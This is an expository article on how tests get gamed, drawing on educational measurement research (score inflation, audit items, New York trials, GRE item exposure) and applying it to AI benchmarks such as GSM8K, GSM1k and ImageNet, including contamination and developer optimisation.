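# Test designs from education that resist gaming, and their use in evaluating AI

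## What it means to game a test

Gaming a test means raising the score on it without a matching gain in the ability the test is meant to measure. Schools, universities and licensing bodies have struggled with this problem for decades. Researchers in educational measurement, the study of how tests work, have described how gaming happens and designed tests that make it harder. AI developers now face a version of the same problem when they score their models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, or fixed procedures for producing them. A model's score can rise faster than its ability for some of the same reasons that a school's can.

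The *construct* is the ability that a test's designers want to measure, such as mathematical reasoning. An *item* is a single question or task. The knowledge and skills that make up the construct form a *domain*, which is usually far too large to test in full.

### A small sample of a large domain

In *Measuring Up*, Daniel Koretz (2008) explains sampling with an invented case. A magazine publisher wants to hire student interns with strong vocabularies. The typical adolescent knows far too many words to test them all, so the publisher picks 40. Words that everybody knows (*bath*, *travel*) or almost nobody knows (*vilipend*, *siliculose*) would be useless, so the list consists of words like *feckless* and *disparage*, which some applicants know and others don't. Such a list ranks the applicants fairly well. The 40 words matter only because an applicant who knows many of them probably knows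 many of the words that the publisher left out.

*Reliability* is the degree to which scores would stay the same with other items, other examiners or another occasion. If the publisher of a vocabulary test had chosen *parsimonious* instead of *feckless*, for example, a few applicants would have scored a point more or less. *Validity* is the degree to which a score supports the conclusion that someone draws from it, so the same test can be more valid for one conclusion than for another. Koretz gives the example of a good final exam in statistics, which is strong evidence that a student has mastered basic statistics but weak evidence about the student's mathematics in general.

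Now suppose someone gets the list and teaches all 40 words to each applicant in a short lesson on the way to the test. Nearly everyone scores high, and applicants who paid attention in the lesson outscore applicants with larger vocabularies who did not. The scores are no longer a guide to how well applicants know words off the list, even though there was nothing wrong with the 40 words and the applicants really do know them. Koretz calls this *score inflation*, a rise in scores larger than the rise in the ability they represent.

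*Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems* (Koretz and Béguin, 2010) treats score inflation as one case of Campbell's law, which Donald Campbell formulated in the 1970s. The law holds that the more people use a quantitative indicator to make social decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it was meant to monitor. One of Campbell's examples was a teaching experiment in Texarkana, where private contractors whose pay depended on pupils' test gains taught the answers to items on the final test.

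Koretz (2015), in *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability*, quotes a 1951 warning by E. F. Lindquist, a pioneer of standardized achievement tests, that whatever a widely used test measures tends to become the real objective of teaching. Little depended on test scores at the time. Koretz adds that strong pressure felt by teachers to raise scores is enough to inflate them, even without formal rewards or penalties, as it was in the district where he and his colleagues first measured the effect.

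### Test weights and inference weights

*Toward a Framework for Validating Gains Under High-Stakes Conditions* (Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton, 2001) proposed a way to tell meaningful score gains from inflated ones. Its model treats a test as a collection of *performance elements*, which are all the aspects of performance that affect either the score or the conclusion people draw from it. Examples include solving a linear equation, reading a graph, and crossing out implausible answers to a multiple-choice question.

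Each element has a test weight and an inference weight. The test weight is how strongly the score responds to the element. In Koretz and Béguin's notation, if the score ζ is some function of performance on the elements, π₁ to πₙ, then the test weight of element i is the partial derivative

λᵢ = ∂ζ / ∂πᵢ

This is the rate at which the score changes when performance on that element improves slightly and everything else stays the same. On a test that simply adds up marks, it is the share of the marks that depend on the element.

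An element's inference weight is how much it matters to the construct. There is no formula for it, and Koretz and Béguin acknowledge that people usually specify inference weights vaguely and incompletely. Arguments about whether a gain is real often depend on these weights. Shortly after the No Child Left Behind Act raised the stakes of American state tests, a panel considered whether the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal survey of pupils' attainment, could be used to check the states' results. It concluded that any growth on NAEP should confirm growth on a state test, because the two tests differed in format, difficulty and other respects. Koretz and Béguin object that this confuses the state test with the ability it measures. Format usually has an inference weight of zero, so a gain that shrinks when the format changes is suspect.

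Comparing the two kinds of weight shows where a test is open to gaming. Some elements count toward both the score and the construct, though seldom in the same proportion. Many more matter to the construct but have a test weight of zero, because the test has no room for them. This is true even when a test covers every topic in the official curriculum, since an examiner can ask about any topic in many ways. Other elements raise the score but don't matter to the construct. A test writer unintentionally creates one by always drawing straight-line graphs with a positive slope and intercept, because pupils can then do well by learning to handle only that kind of graph.

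When little depends on the scores, these mismatches do modest harm. Pupils who are good at one part of mathematics tend to be good at the others, so the tested part is a fair guide to the whole, and a small sample mainly adds some random error. High stakes weaken this link because once teachers concentrate on the tested elements, performance on those elements improves independently of the rest, and gains on the test stop predicting gains elsewhere. *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education* (Ho and Polikoff, 2025) builds on this framework and accepts its main lesson, that evidence that a test works when stakes are low is not enough to justify using it when they are high.

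Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a construct has ten elements, each with an inference weight of 0.1, and that a class has 50% mastery of each. The test covers four of them, each with a test weight of 0.25, and the other six have a test weight of zero. Both the test score and mastery of the domain start at 50%. The teacher then drills the four tested elements until the class reaches 90% on them. The score rises by 40 points, but mastery of the domain rises by only 4 × 0.1 × 40 = 16 points, so 24 of the 40 points are inflation. If the drilling takes time away from the other six elements and the class falls to 40% on them, mastery of the domain rises by only 10 points. A large enough drop on those six would leave mastery of the domain below 50%.

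| What happens to the class | Change in score | Change in domain |
|---|---|---|
| All ten elements rise to 90% | +40 | +40 |
| Tested four rise to 90%, other six stay at 50% | +40 | +16 |
| Tested four rise to 90%, other six fall to 40% | +40 | +10 |
| Tested four rise to 90%, other six fall to 20% | +40 | −2 |

The score is the same in every row. Nobody could tell these classes apart without some evidence from outside the four tested elements.

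### Reallocation, coaching and cheating

Koretz sorts test preparation into seven kinds. Teaching more, working harder and working more effectively produce real learning, at least up to a point. The other four, reallocation, alignment, coaching and cheating, can inflate scores.

*Reallocation* shifts preparation towards what the test covers and away from relevant material it omits, as the drilling teacher in the example did. Some reallocation is desirable: if a test shows that ninth-graders cannot solve basic equations, their teachers should spend more time on equations. The harm depends on what the teachers drop. *Alignment* means matching tests and teaching to official curriculum standards, and many policymakers believe it protects against score inflation. Koretz (2005), in *Alignment, High Stakes, and the Inflation of Test Scores*, argues that this protection is insufficient. An aligned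 test is still a small sample of the material, and Koretz regards alignment as a form of reallocation.

*Coaching* is preparation for features of a test that are incidental to what the test is meant to measure. Koretz and Béguin take an example from a commercial preparation book for the tenth-grade mathematics test in Massachusetts. Items on the Pythagorean theorem, which relates the three sides of a right-angled triangle, generally had whole-number answers, so the book advised students to memorize two common ratios, 3:4:5 and 5:12:13, and their multiples. A student who has memorized them can see that a right-angled triangle with short sides of 6 and 8 has a longest side of 10. The ratios don't help if the short sides are 4 and 5, because the longest side is then the square root of 41, about 6.4.

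Reallocation and coaching distort scores in different ways. After reallocation, students may truly have mastered the tested elements, and the mistake is to treat those elements as representative of the rest. Coaching makes the score misleading even about the tested elements, since the student who memorized the ratios may not understand the theorem. In the ten-element example, if half of the rise on the four tested elements came from such tricks, the class's true level on them would be 70%. With the other six unchanged, the gain across the domain would be 8 points instead of 16. According to Koretz, limiting reallocation requires varying the content from year to year, while limiting coaching requires varying incidental details, such as how items present a problem and what earns marks.

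The line between the two can blur. The same Massachusetts book told students that the test often used the rule that any two sides of a triangle add up to more than the third. The rule is real geometry, but it is one of many small facts the test writers could have picked, and Koretz and Béguin would count drilling it as coaching unless it matters in its own right. Coaching can also make scores more valid, as when young children who have never filled in a machine-readable answer sheet get the few minutes of practice they need with one.

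*Cheating* means breaking the rules, such as by teaching from a stolen test paper or altering answers. Koretz mostly leaves it aside because it can arise under almost any test design. A comment in the Nonpartisan Education Review disputes that emphasis. It cites John J. Cannell's study of the mid-1980s, which blamed inflated scores mostly on cheating, corruption and lax security, and it accuses Koretz and his colleagues of misrepresenting Cannell's work. The disagreement matters because better security would prevent inflation caused by stolen papers but would do much less about inflation caused by predictable ones. Koretz cites one finding that suggests predictability is at least part of the cause. Gains were larger on items covering material that had carried heavy weight in earlier years, which would happen if teachers studied past papers but would not obviously result from theft of the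 current one.

Koretz also emphasizes predictability, arguing that most large-scale tests sample their domains sparsely and in much the same way each time. New York's eighth-grade mathematics test had a standard on applying percentages to things such as taxes, discounts and interest. Over five years, the test included 12 items on that standard. Eleven of them gave a quantity and a percentage and asked for the product, or for the product added to or subtracted from the original quantity. Test makers repeat themselves because adapting an old item costs less than inventing a new one, surprises on an important test bring protests from parents and teachers, and similar items make it easier to compare one year's results with the next. But using similar items to reduce random error also makes scores easier to inflate. Koretz concludes that the estimates of achievement become more precise but are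 often badly misleading.

### Benchmarks for AI models

An AI benchmark is much like a school test. An evaluator gives a model a set of items, a program or a person marks each answer, and the evaluator usually averages the marks into one score. GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school mathematics word problems, is a simple example. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) identifies its construct as multi-step mathematical reasoning, its task as giving a short answer to a word problem, and its scoring rule as exact match, which gives credit only for an answer identical to the one in the key.

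Each of these choices can bring in elements unrelated to the construct. Truong, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Measurement Science Roadmap*, report that about 8.8% of GSM8K's items had faults, including one whose marking accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". Leaving off the cents is a performance element that raises the score but has no bearing on mathematical reasoning. When the faulty items were removed, DeepSeek-R1 moved from ninth of eleven models to second. Evaluators often miss such problems because they keep only the average score. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for publishing the result on every item, since evaluators cannot tell a real improvement from the effect of leaked questions using the average alone.

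High scores are valuable to the people who build models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes how benchmarks influence which model counts as stronger and which training methods developers adopt. Truong and colleagues add that leaderboards, which rank models by score, guide research effort and deployment decisions, and that benchmarks increasingly function as targets for optimization. A company whose model leads a ranking gains reputation, and a researcher whose method raises a score has a result to publish. Developers are closer to teachers than to pupils in this respect, because they decide how to prepare the model and are under pressure to raise its score.

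Developers can inflate a benchmark score in two ways that are easy to confuse. The first, nicknamed "benchmaxxing", is to optimize towards the benchmark without training on its items. The developer may write practice items that resemble the benchmark's, tune the model to its answer format, or guess what the grader rewards. The second is to train on the items themselves. *Contamination* is the presence of a benchmark's items or answers in a model's training data, and a contaminated model can score well by recalling them.

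Optimizing towards a benchmark corresponds to reallocation and coaching, and like reallocation it can produce real ability. A model that trains on a broad range of new algebra problems may get better at algebra. The usual sign of inflation is a high score on the familiar benchmark and a lower one on new or slightly altered items. Contamination is closer to a leaked exam paper, and its clearest sign is a model that reproduces test items found nowhere in its input, as some models released in 2026 do. Unlike most leaks, contamination doesn't require a culprit, because developers train models on enormous quantities of text. Bean and colleagues consider it likely even when everyone acts in good faith.

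Bean and colleagues also describe a slower process that doesn't quite fit either description. When a field spends years trying to improve on one benchmark, researchers keep the techniques that happen to suit it and abandon others. The methods end up fitted to that benchmark even if nobody has trained a model on its items or set out to game it. Benchmarks that reuse human exams also inherit the exams' regularities. The AIME, an American mathematics competition, forbids calculators, so its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic manageable. A model's score on it is poor evidence of how the model would handle awkward numbers, much as the Massachusetts items were poor evidence about triangles with awkward sides.

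To judge how far a score is inflated, one has to know what the test was meant to measure, and many benchmark authors leave this unclear. Bean and colleagues searched 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, and found 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models. Twenty-nine experts reviewed these papers using a common set of questions. They found that 78.2% of the papers defined what the benchmark measured. Of those definitions, 47.8% were contested, which was typical of benchmarks for qualities like harmlessness, so only about four benchmarks in ten had a widely accepted definition. Just over half of the papers (53.4%) offered evidence that the benchmark measured what its authors intended, and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing results. In 12.3% of cases, the authors took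 all their items from readily available datasets, and in another 27.0% they took some.

These percentages are approximate because reviewers who coded the same paper agreed only moderately well, and because the review left out benchmarks that companies release without submitting them to a conference. An error of a few points would not change the central problem. If a benchmark is published without a statement of what it measures, its items have no inference weights, and no one can tell how much of a rising score is inflation. Where the construct is clear, the design of the test can make gaming harder or make it easier to detect. Educators have developed seven such designs that evaluators have also tried on AI: audit questions that check the gains on a test's predictable items, secret question banks, generated variants of questions, transfer tasks that pose unfamiliar problems, oral examinations,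 performance tests of practical work, and marking criteria hidden from the test taker.

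## Audit questions in New York's school tests and in GSM1k

When scores rise on one test, researchers can use a second test of the same subject, called an *audit test*, to help check whether pupils have learned more of the subject or only how to do well on the first test. Learning the subject should raise scores on both tests, while preparing for the first test's peculiarities should mainly raise scores on that test. An audit test works best when little depends on the result, because nobody then has much reason to prepare for it. The usual audit test in the United States is NAEP, the federal survey of pupils' attainment.

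### State tests compared with NAEP

*Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* (Koretz, Jennings and colleagues, 2016) reviews several studies that found gains on state tests two to six times as large as gains on NAEP. Kentucky's NAEP scores did not rise, but scores on the state's own fourth-grade reading test rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the original group to above roughly three-quarters of it.

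The difference was also large on New York's eighth-grade mathematics test. Over the first three years of the state's testing programme, the average score rose nearly seven times as much as New York's NAEP average over the four years spanning that period. The state's education commissioner and the head of its Board of Regents said publicly that the state results were misleading. They promised to make the tests less predictable and to support research on score inflation.

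Score inflation also varies between groups of pupils. On some state tests, poor, Black and Hispanic pupils appeared to be catching up with white pupils, but audit tests did not show the same progress. Where a school's rating depends on how many pupils pass, teachers have a reason to concentrate on pupils expected to score just below the pass mark. These pupils make extra progress on high-stakes tests but not on low-stakes ones.

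NAEP has limits as an audit, however. Koretz and Béguin point out that it covers only three grades and does not run every year. Its scores are on a different scale from the state's, schools may exclude different pupils from the two tests, and pupils may not try hard on a test that has no consequences for them. A comparison with NAEP can therefore provide good evidence that a state has a problem, but it usually can't show which schools or types of question are responsible.

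### Putting the audit inside the test

Koretz and Béguin proposed putting the audit items in the high-stakes test itself, a design they called a *self-monitoring assessment*. Pupils then answer the audit items and the ordinary ones on the same day and with the same motivation. If they do much better on the ordinary items than expected from their performance on the audit items, their scores may be inflated.

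*Content audit items* cover material that matters to the construct but that the test usually leaves out, so they can detect reallocation. *Style audit items* cover familiar material in an unfamiliar form, so they can detect coaching. For example, a style audit version of the Pythagorean items that pupils can answer from memorized ratios might provide a calculator and ask for an answer that isn't a whole number.

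To choose audit items, the designers must first decide what the test is supposed to measure, and then look through past papers and marking schemes for patterns. Commercial preparation books show which patterns teachers already know about. Repetitions are easy to spot by comparing old papers, but omissions are harder because the designers have to keep in mind everything the test could have included.

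Without audit items, the ordinary yearly statistics usually hide score inflation because of the way testing agencies compare one year with the next. An agency can't reuse a whole test, so it repeats a few *linking items* to put both years' scores on one scale. Suppose that 60% of pupils answer the linking items correctly in the first year and 70% in the second. The agency assumes that the items are as hard as before and concludes that the pupils have improved. If the rise came from drilling on items of that kind, the agency mistakes the effect of drilling for a gain in ability. A new item that only 55% answer correctly then looks hard, although it may be an average item that pupils haven't been drilled on.

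Agencies often make this comparison with *item response theory*, a family of statistical models that estimate each test taker's ability and each item's difficulty from right and wrong answers. In the version that Koretz and Béguin use, the probability of a correct answer is

P = γ + (1 − γ) / (1 + e^(−α(θ − β)))

where θ is the person's ability, β is the item's difficulty, α is how sharply the item separates stronger from weaker test takers, and γ is the chance of guessing the answer. Linking holds the difficulty β of the repeated items fixed. If coaching has made those items easier, the model can account for the better answers only by raising its estimates of θ, and the inflation becomes part of the scale.

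The timing of the audit therefore matters. If the audit items are in the test from its first year, before anyone could prepare, the agency knows how hard they are compared with the ordinary items and can watch for changes in that difference. But the designers don't yet know which patterns will recur or which ones teachers will exploit, and teachers may come to know the audit items too. To reduce that risk, Koretz and Béguin suggest trying several sets of audit items in the first year and then rotating them.

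An agency that adds audit items after a test is in use can aim them at known patterns and known preparation methods, but it has no baseline. If pupils do worse on the new items, it can't tell whether those items are harder or the old scores are inflated. It may also miss the large inflation that often occurs in a test's first few years. It can still check whether the difference is greater in schools where it would expect more test preparation. An early study in Kentucky made a similar comparison using new and reused items. In three of four comparisons in mathematics, new items were modestly harder relative to reused ones in schools whose scores had risen more, but the study found no such relationship in reading.

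Another way to get a baseline is to give both kinds of item to pupils in a place where the high-stakes test has no influence. This is expensive, and the participating schools gain little. These pupils may also have followed a different curriculum, or may skip difficult questions on a test that doesn't count.

### The New York trials

Researchers got their first chance to try self-monitoring assessments in New York. Koretz and colleagues ran three trials with the state's mathematics tests in grades 4, 7 and 8. They already had strong evidence that New York's scores were inflated, so they wanted to find out whether audit items could detect it.

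They compared the state's curriculum standards with past papers and with broader frameworks from NAEP and Massachusetts, and then chose audit items of four kinds:

- **Material outside New York's standards**, but important in the NAEP or Massachusetts frameworks.
- **Standards that the state had never tested**, especially those calling for critical thinking. One required pupils to solve inequalities, including those that involve multiplying or dividing by a negative number.
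- **A slightly broader reading of a narrow standard.** Some standards came close to dictating the question, such as one about the angles formed when a line crosses two parallel lines.
- **Variety that the ordinary items lacked.** A standard might cover several ways of transforming a shape on a grid, for instance, while the test items only ever rotated it.

In one trial, the researchers put six audit items into each version of a separate statewide field test, which the state used to try out new questions. The samples were small, and pupils had little reason to do their best. A follow-up trial therefore used the real test, with many more pupils but at most four audit items per pupil. Because of worries about score inflation, New York had lengthened its tests and added items on previously untested standards. In the remaining trial, the researchers treated those items as the audit.

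None of the trials had a baseline from before teachers began preparing pupils for the test. The researchers set out the resulting problem roughly as follows:

audit score = achievement + error

ordinary score = achievement + inflation + other differences + error

Subtracting the first from the second gives a gap that reflects both inflation and the "other differences", such as one set of items being harder. The researchers therefore checked whether the gap was wider for pupils whose scores were more likely to be inflated. Their main comparison used pupils who had scored up to three marks below the pass mark the previous year, since teachers had the most direct incentive to drill them.

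Many of the audits were too short to give dependable results. The researchers set aside nearly half of the test versions because the gap between the two scores was too unreliable, leaving 13 versions.

| Grade | Usable versions | Was the gap wider for pupils just below the pass mark? |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | Yes, in all seven |
| 7 | 2 | Yes, in both |
| 8 | 4 | In one version from the real test; close to zero in the other. No clear pattern in the two field-test versions |

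The fourth-grade results were statistically significant in all seven versions. Poverty and race were less strongly and less consistently related to the gap. For example, in the fourth-grade trial that used previously untested standards, the effect of a pupil's poverty was about a third as large as that of being just below the pass mark. Many of the versions the researchers had set aside also showed a wider gap for pupils just below the mark, or for schools with many such pupils.

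The null results have several possible causes. The researchers had kept many audit items close to the ordinary ones so that they would not be harder for irrelevant reasons, and some were probably too close to detect anything. In most seventh-grade versions, the audit items were barely harder than the ordinary ones. In eighth grade, the items on untested standards formed a fairly reliable measure, but pupils' scores on them were very similar to their scores on the rest of the test. The researchers suspect that the state had made the whole eighth-grade test less predictable, so the audit items no longer stood out. If so, the null result may reflect an improvement in the test.

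Differences in item difficulty, as well as inflation, could explain the positive results. Suppose the audit items are slightly harder for everyone, by 0.3 units in the formula above, with α set to 1 and no guessing. A pupil who gets 95% of the ordinary items right would get about 93% of the audit items right. A pupil on 60% would fall to 53%, and a pupil on 10% would fall to 8%. The gap is widest for pupils of middling attainment, who include those just below the pass mark. The fourth-grade audit items were harder than the ordinary ones, and the researchers' main model did not adjust for pupils' overall attainment. Some of the fourth-grade pattern could therefore have arisen without any coaching.

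The trials make it plausible that audit items can detect score inflation, but they don't provide a dependable way to measure it at a given school. The main obstacle was too few audit items, not too few pupils. Each added item makes the test longer or replaces an ordinary one.

### Objections from Phelps and from other measurement experts

Phelps (2010), in *The Source of Lake Wobegon*, disputes the claim that high stakes cause score inflation and blames lax security. The title refers to a fictional town where all the children are above average. In 1987 John Cannell, a physician in West Virginia, reported that every American state was scoring above the national average on commercial elementary-school tests. Districts bought these tests and ran them without outside supervision. Staff could look at the questions beforehand, allow extra time, reuse the same paper year after year and mark the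 answers themselves.

According to Phelps, all but one of the tests in Cannell's data had low stakes, because no law or regulation attached important consequences to the results. Phelps found no sign in the data that high stakes increased score inflation. If anything, inflation was greater without them. Inflation was most closely related to a state's general attainment, and traditionally weak states showed more of it. A comment in the Nonpartisan Education Review similarly argues that the tests in Koretz's 1990 study had no stakes.

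Part of this dispute is over the meaning of "high-stakes". In the 1980s, researchers often called a test high-stakes if newspapers published the results, while Phelps reserves the term for tests with consequences set out in law or regulation. Koretz holds that pressure to raise scores is enough to inflate them, even without formal rewards. Phelps accepts that administrators wanted good results to advertise, so both sides agree that people had a motive to inflate scores on these tests.

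Koretz and Phelps still disagree about how the scores rose. A comparison with NAEP can't settle this, since a stolen paper and months of drilling would both raise the state score and leave the NAEP score unchanged. Audit items inside the test are more informative, because a teacher who leaked the whole paper or corrected pupils' answers would tend to raise scores on those items too. A gap between the audit items and the others therefore points more towards preparation for predictable questions. The New York results give some support to Koretz's account there, but they don't show that Phelps is wrong about the loosely supervised tests of the 1980s, where cheating was much easier.

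Specialists in test statistics also criticized the design of self-monitoring assessments. Sinharay, Haberman and Zwick (2010) published a short comment in the same journal, *Issues With Self-Monitoring Assessments*. Koretz and Béguin had already acknowledged that the tests would be complicated to build and that inflation makes it hard to put scores on a common scale. They rejected the simpler idea of making the whole test unpredictable because it would require too many new items and make it harder to compare one year with another.

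Koretz and Béguin also foresaw a political problem with audits, because everyone in an accountability system wants scores to rise and an audit can only leave the reported gains unchanged or reduce them. They concluded that audits would need either a change in policy or an independent body with no stake in high scores.

### GSM1k, a fresh copy of an AI benchmark

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes an audit test for GSM8K, the benchmark of grade-school word problems. Researchers at Scale AI, a company that supplies data for AI development, commissioned 1,205 new problems, which they called GSM1k. GSM8K had been public since 2021, so its problems could easily have entered the models' training data. The new problems could not have, so a model that had merely memorized GSM8K should do worse on them.

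The comparison depends on the two tests being equally hard. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one that needed a set number of steps, using only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The writers could not use language models. Other people checked each problem and solved it without seeing the answer, and the researchers discarded it if the two answers disagreed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed all the checks. The researchers dropped another 170 so that the answers would be about as large as those in GSM8K, since models tend to make more mistakes with large numbers. The project cost about $180,000.

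The researchers tested the match in three ways:

- **Telling the problems apart.** Nineteen people looked at sets of five problems, four from GSM8K and one from GSM1k, and tried to pick out the new one. They succeeded 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%.
- **Solving them under time pressure.** Fourteen people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems in 15 minutes and 4.36 GSM1k problems in the same time, so the new test was no harder for them and perhaps slightly easier.
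- **Testing older models.** GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predated GSM8K, scored about the same on both tests.

The human solvers and older models play the same role as the pupils in another district in Koretz and Béguin's design. They show how hard the two sets of items are for test takers who haven't prepared for either. This baseline is imperfect because problems that are equally hard for people may not be equally hard for a model, and the two older models were much weaker than the models being checked.

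The largest drops from GSM8K to GSM1k were about 8 percentage points. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems, as did models in the Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families to a lesser extent. Several little-known models near the top of a public leaderboard also did substantially worse. The leading models of the time, including those in the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, showed little or no drop, and some Claude models did slightly better on GSM1k. Chance alone produces differences of a point or two on tests of about this size, so a drop across a whole family is stronger evidence than a small drop in a single model.

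A model with an inflated GSM8K score may still be able to do the mathematics. Phi-2, a small model, scored 6 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, but it still solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as a model over 25 times its size.

### Memorization and other causes of the gap

To test whether memorization explained the drops, Zhang and colleagues measured how likely each model was to produce the text of GSM8K. A language model assigns a probability to each successive piece of text, and it tends to assign higher probabilities to passages from its training data. For each problem, the researchers added up the logarithms of these probabilities and divided the sum by the number of characters, so that they could compare different models.

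Models that assigned higher probability to the GSM8K text also tended to have larger drops, with a rank correlation of 0.36 (1 would mean that the two orderings matched exactly). The relationship is modest, and some models clearly do not fit it. Math-Shepherd, a model tuned for mathematics, had one of the largest drops but did not assign the text an especially high probability. The Llemma models assigned it a high probability and showed almost no drop. Their developers had published the training data, which contained a handful of GSM8K problems.

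Zhang and colleagues conclude that contamination is only part of the explanation. Developers may also have collected similar practice problems, or kept whichever version of a model scored best. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Math-Shepherd's training feedback may have carried information about the correct chains of reasoning. But a model that has seen a few test items may gain nothing from them.

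The small drops among leading models could mean that their developers had removed test items more carefully, or that the models were good enough to solve the problems whether or not they had seen them. Zhang and colleagues favour the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop. The company seems unlikely to have protected only its largest model from contamination.

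### When the new test is simply harder

A drop on a new test can also mean that the new test is harder. The best-known example comes from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs long used to compare image-recognition models. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test set by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models stayed in nearly the same order, and gains on the old test came with larger gains on the new one. The researchers therefore attributed the drop to slightly harder images rather than to years of tuning to the old test set.

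*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced much of the drop to how the images had been matched. Recht and colleagues had selected images partly by how often people agreed that a label fitted the picture. Because each image received only a few judgements, some difficult images looked easy by chance and entered the new test. Engstrom and colleagues estimated that this bias accounted for all but about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop.

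GSM1k could have a similar flaw, since its builders estimated difficulty from the number of calculation steps, which they admit is a rough guide. The pattern of results alone doesn't rule this out. As the New York example showed, a slightly harder test lowers middling scores more than high ones, so it could produce large drops among weaker models and small drops among the leaders. But Zhang and colleagues also found that, among models with similar GSM8K scores, some dropped much more than others. A harder test would not easily explain that, and human solvers had found GSM1k no harder than GSM8K. The evidence for inflation is therefore better for GSM1k than for ImageNet.

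GSM1k has a different limitation because it copies GSM8K so closely, repeating its range of mathematics and its style, down to answers that are always positive whole numbers. It can expose a model that has memorized the old problems or learned from practice material too close to them. But a model coached in the general style of GSM8K, or trained heavily on simple arithmetic at the expense of other mathematics, would do well on both tests. In Koretz and Béguin's terms, GSM1k contains neither content audit items nor style audit items. The small drops among the leading models of 2024 show that those models could solve new problems of the same kind, but not how well they reasoned about anything else.

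GSM1k also worked as an audit only while its problems stayed out of training data. The researchers kept the problems private at first, but promised to publish them by June 2025, or earlier if three independently developed open models reached 95% accuracy. They expected that grade-school mathematics would by then be too easy to show differences between new models.

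## Secret question banks, from the GRE to private AI benchmarks

Like the questions in GSM1k, a testing agency's questions, or items, need to stay private. A *held-out set* is a collection of questions that an evaluator keeps from test takers and developers until scoring. Many agencies draw repeatedly on a large secret bank. Reusing questions saves money and makes scores from different dates easier to compare, but each use shows the questions to somebody. *Item exposure* is how often a question has appeared, and so how likely people are to know it in advance.

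### Kaplan and the computerized GRE

The Educational Testing Service (ETS) runs the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), an admissions test for American graduate schools. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Electronic Grad School Test Challenged* (1994), about 420,000 students took the GRE that year, roughly a quarter of them on a computer. The paper version ran four times a year with new questions each time, while the computer version ran almost every day and drew its questions from a pool. The computer version was also *adaptive*, meaning that it chose each question based on the test taker's earlier answers. ETS expected this to prevent students from seeing the same set of questions.

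The Dartmouth's *New computerized test may be tougher* (1993) reported an early warning from the Princeton Review, a rival coaching company, that if many students took the test on one day, they would together see a large share of the questions.

In 1994 Kaplan, the largest test preparation company in the United States, tried this by sending about 20 employees to take the test once each and remember what they could (22 employees in nine cities, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Kaplan Settles Dispute Over Computer Exams*). Kaplan told ETS that they had collected 70% to 80% of the questions, even though it hadn't assigned anyone a particular part to memorize. It showed the questions to ETS but did not distribute them. ETS's president, Nancy Cole, said there was no evidence that anyone's results had been compromised. She also pointed out that coaching companies had a financial reason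 to oppose computer testing, because they could no longer fill large classes before a few fixed test dates.

ETS sued Kaplan for copyright infringement, and the court papers revealed more about the pool. *ETS and Test Cheating*, by FairTest, a group that campaigns against standardized tests, reports that ETS used a single pool from November 1993 to September 1994 and a second one for the next three months. But ETS had told the New York State Senate that the GRE used many pools at once. A year before the launch, two ETS test developers had written that a group might memorize parts of the pool and combine them. Cole said in her deposition that one or two good memorizers could have given a later test taker a substantial advantage. She was also concerned about how much the tests taken by Kaplan's employees had overlapped.

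ETS suspended the computer test for the last week of December 1994 and promised to show each question to a smaller share of students. It also planned to add question pools and hundreds of questions, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *ETS postpones changes to GRE format until 1999* (1995). *ETS Settles Lawsuit Against Kaplan Over Alleged Misuse of Test Questions* (Viadero, 1998) reports that Kaplan paid $150,000 in the settlement and agreed not to memorize and reproduce ETS questions again.

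### Why an adaptive test overuses its best questions

The overlap that worried Cole is a natural result of how adaptive tests choose their questions. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Efficiency*, a textbook chapter on designing AI benchmarks, describes the procedure as a loop. In outline, the computer does the following:

1. It estimates the test taker's ability, usually starting from the average because it has no answers to go on.
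2. It chooses the unused item that would provide the most information about someone of that ability.
3. It records the answer and updates the estimate.
4. It stops if the estimate is precise enough or the test has reached a set length. Otherwise it returns to the second step.

The agency must already know how hard each item is and how sharply it separates stronger from weaker test takers, which it learns from earlier answers. In the item response model from the New York discussion, these are β and α. If nobody can guess the answer, the information from an item is

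I = α² × P × (1 − P)

where P is the probability that this test taker answers correctly. P × (1 − P) is largest, at 0.25, when the test taker has an even chance. It falls to 0.09 when the chance is 90%, because a correct answer is then no surprise. The computer therefore looks for questions near the limit of what a person can do, and strong students often feel that the test is getting harder as they go.

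Because the formula squares α, a sharp item has a large advantage. An item with α = 2 provides 4 × 0.09 = 0.36 units of information even about someone with a 90% chance of answering it correctly, compared with 0.25 from a perfectly matched item with α = 1. The sharpest items are the best choice for a wide range of people, so the computer seldom picks many of the others. Everyone also starts from the same estimate, so without some randomness everyone would get the same first question.

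Georgiadou, Triantafillou and Economides (2007), in *A Review of Item Exposure Control Strategies for Computerized Adaptive Testing*, warn that test takers may learn the overused items in advance. The computer then overestimates their ability, as happens when pupils have drilled on linking items. Neglected items are also a problem, because the agency has paid for questions it hardly uses.

### Limiting how often each question appears

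A simple remedy is to choose at random among several of the most informative items. Sympson and Hetter proposed a more exact method in 1985. It separates the probability that the computer selects an item as the best choice, P(S), from the probability that it presents the item once selected, P(A|S). Multiplying the two gives the item's overall exposure:

P(A) = P(S) × P(A|S)

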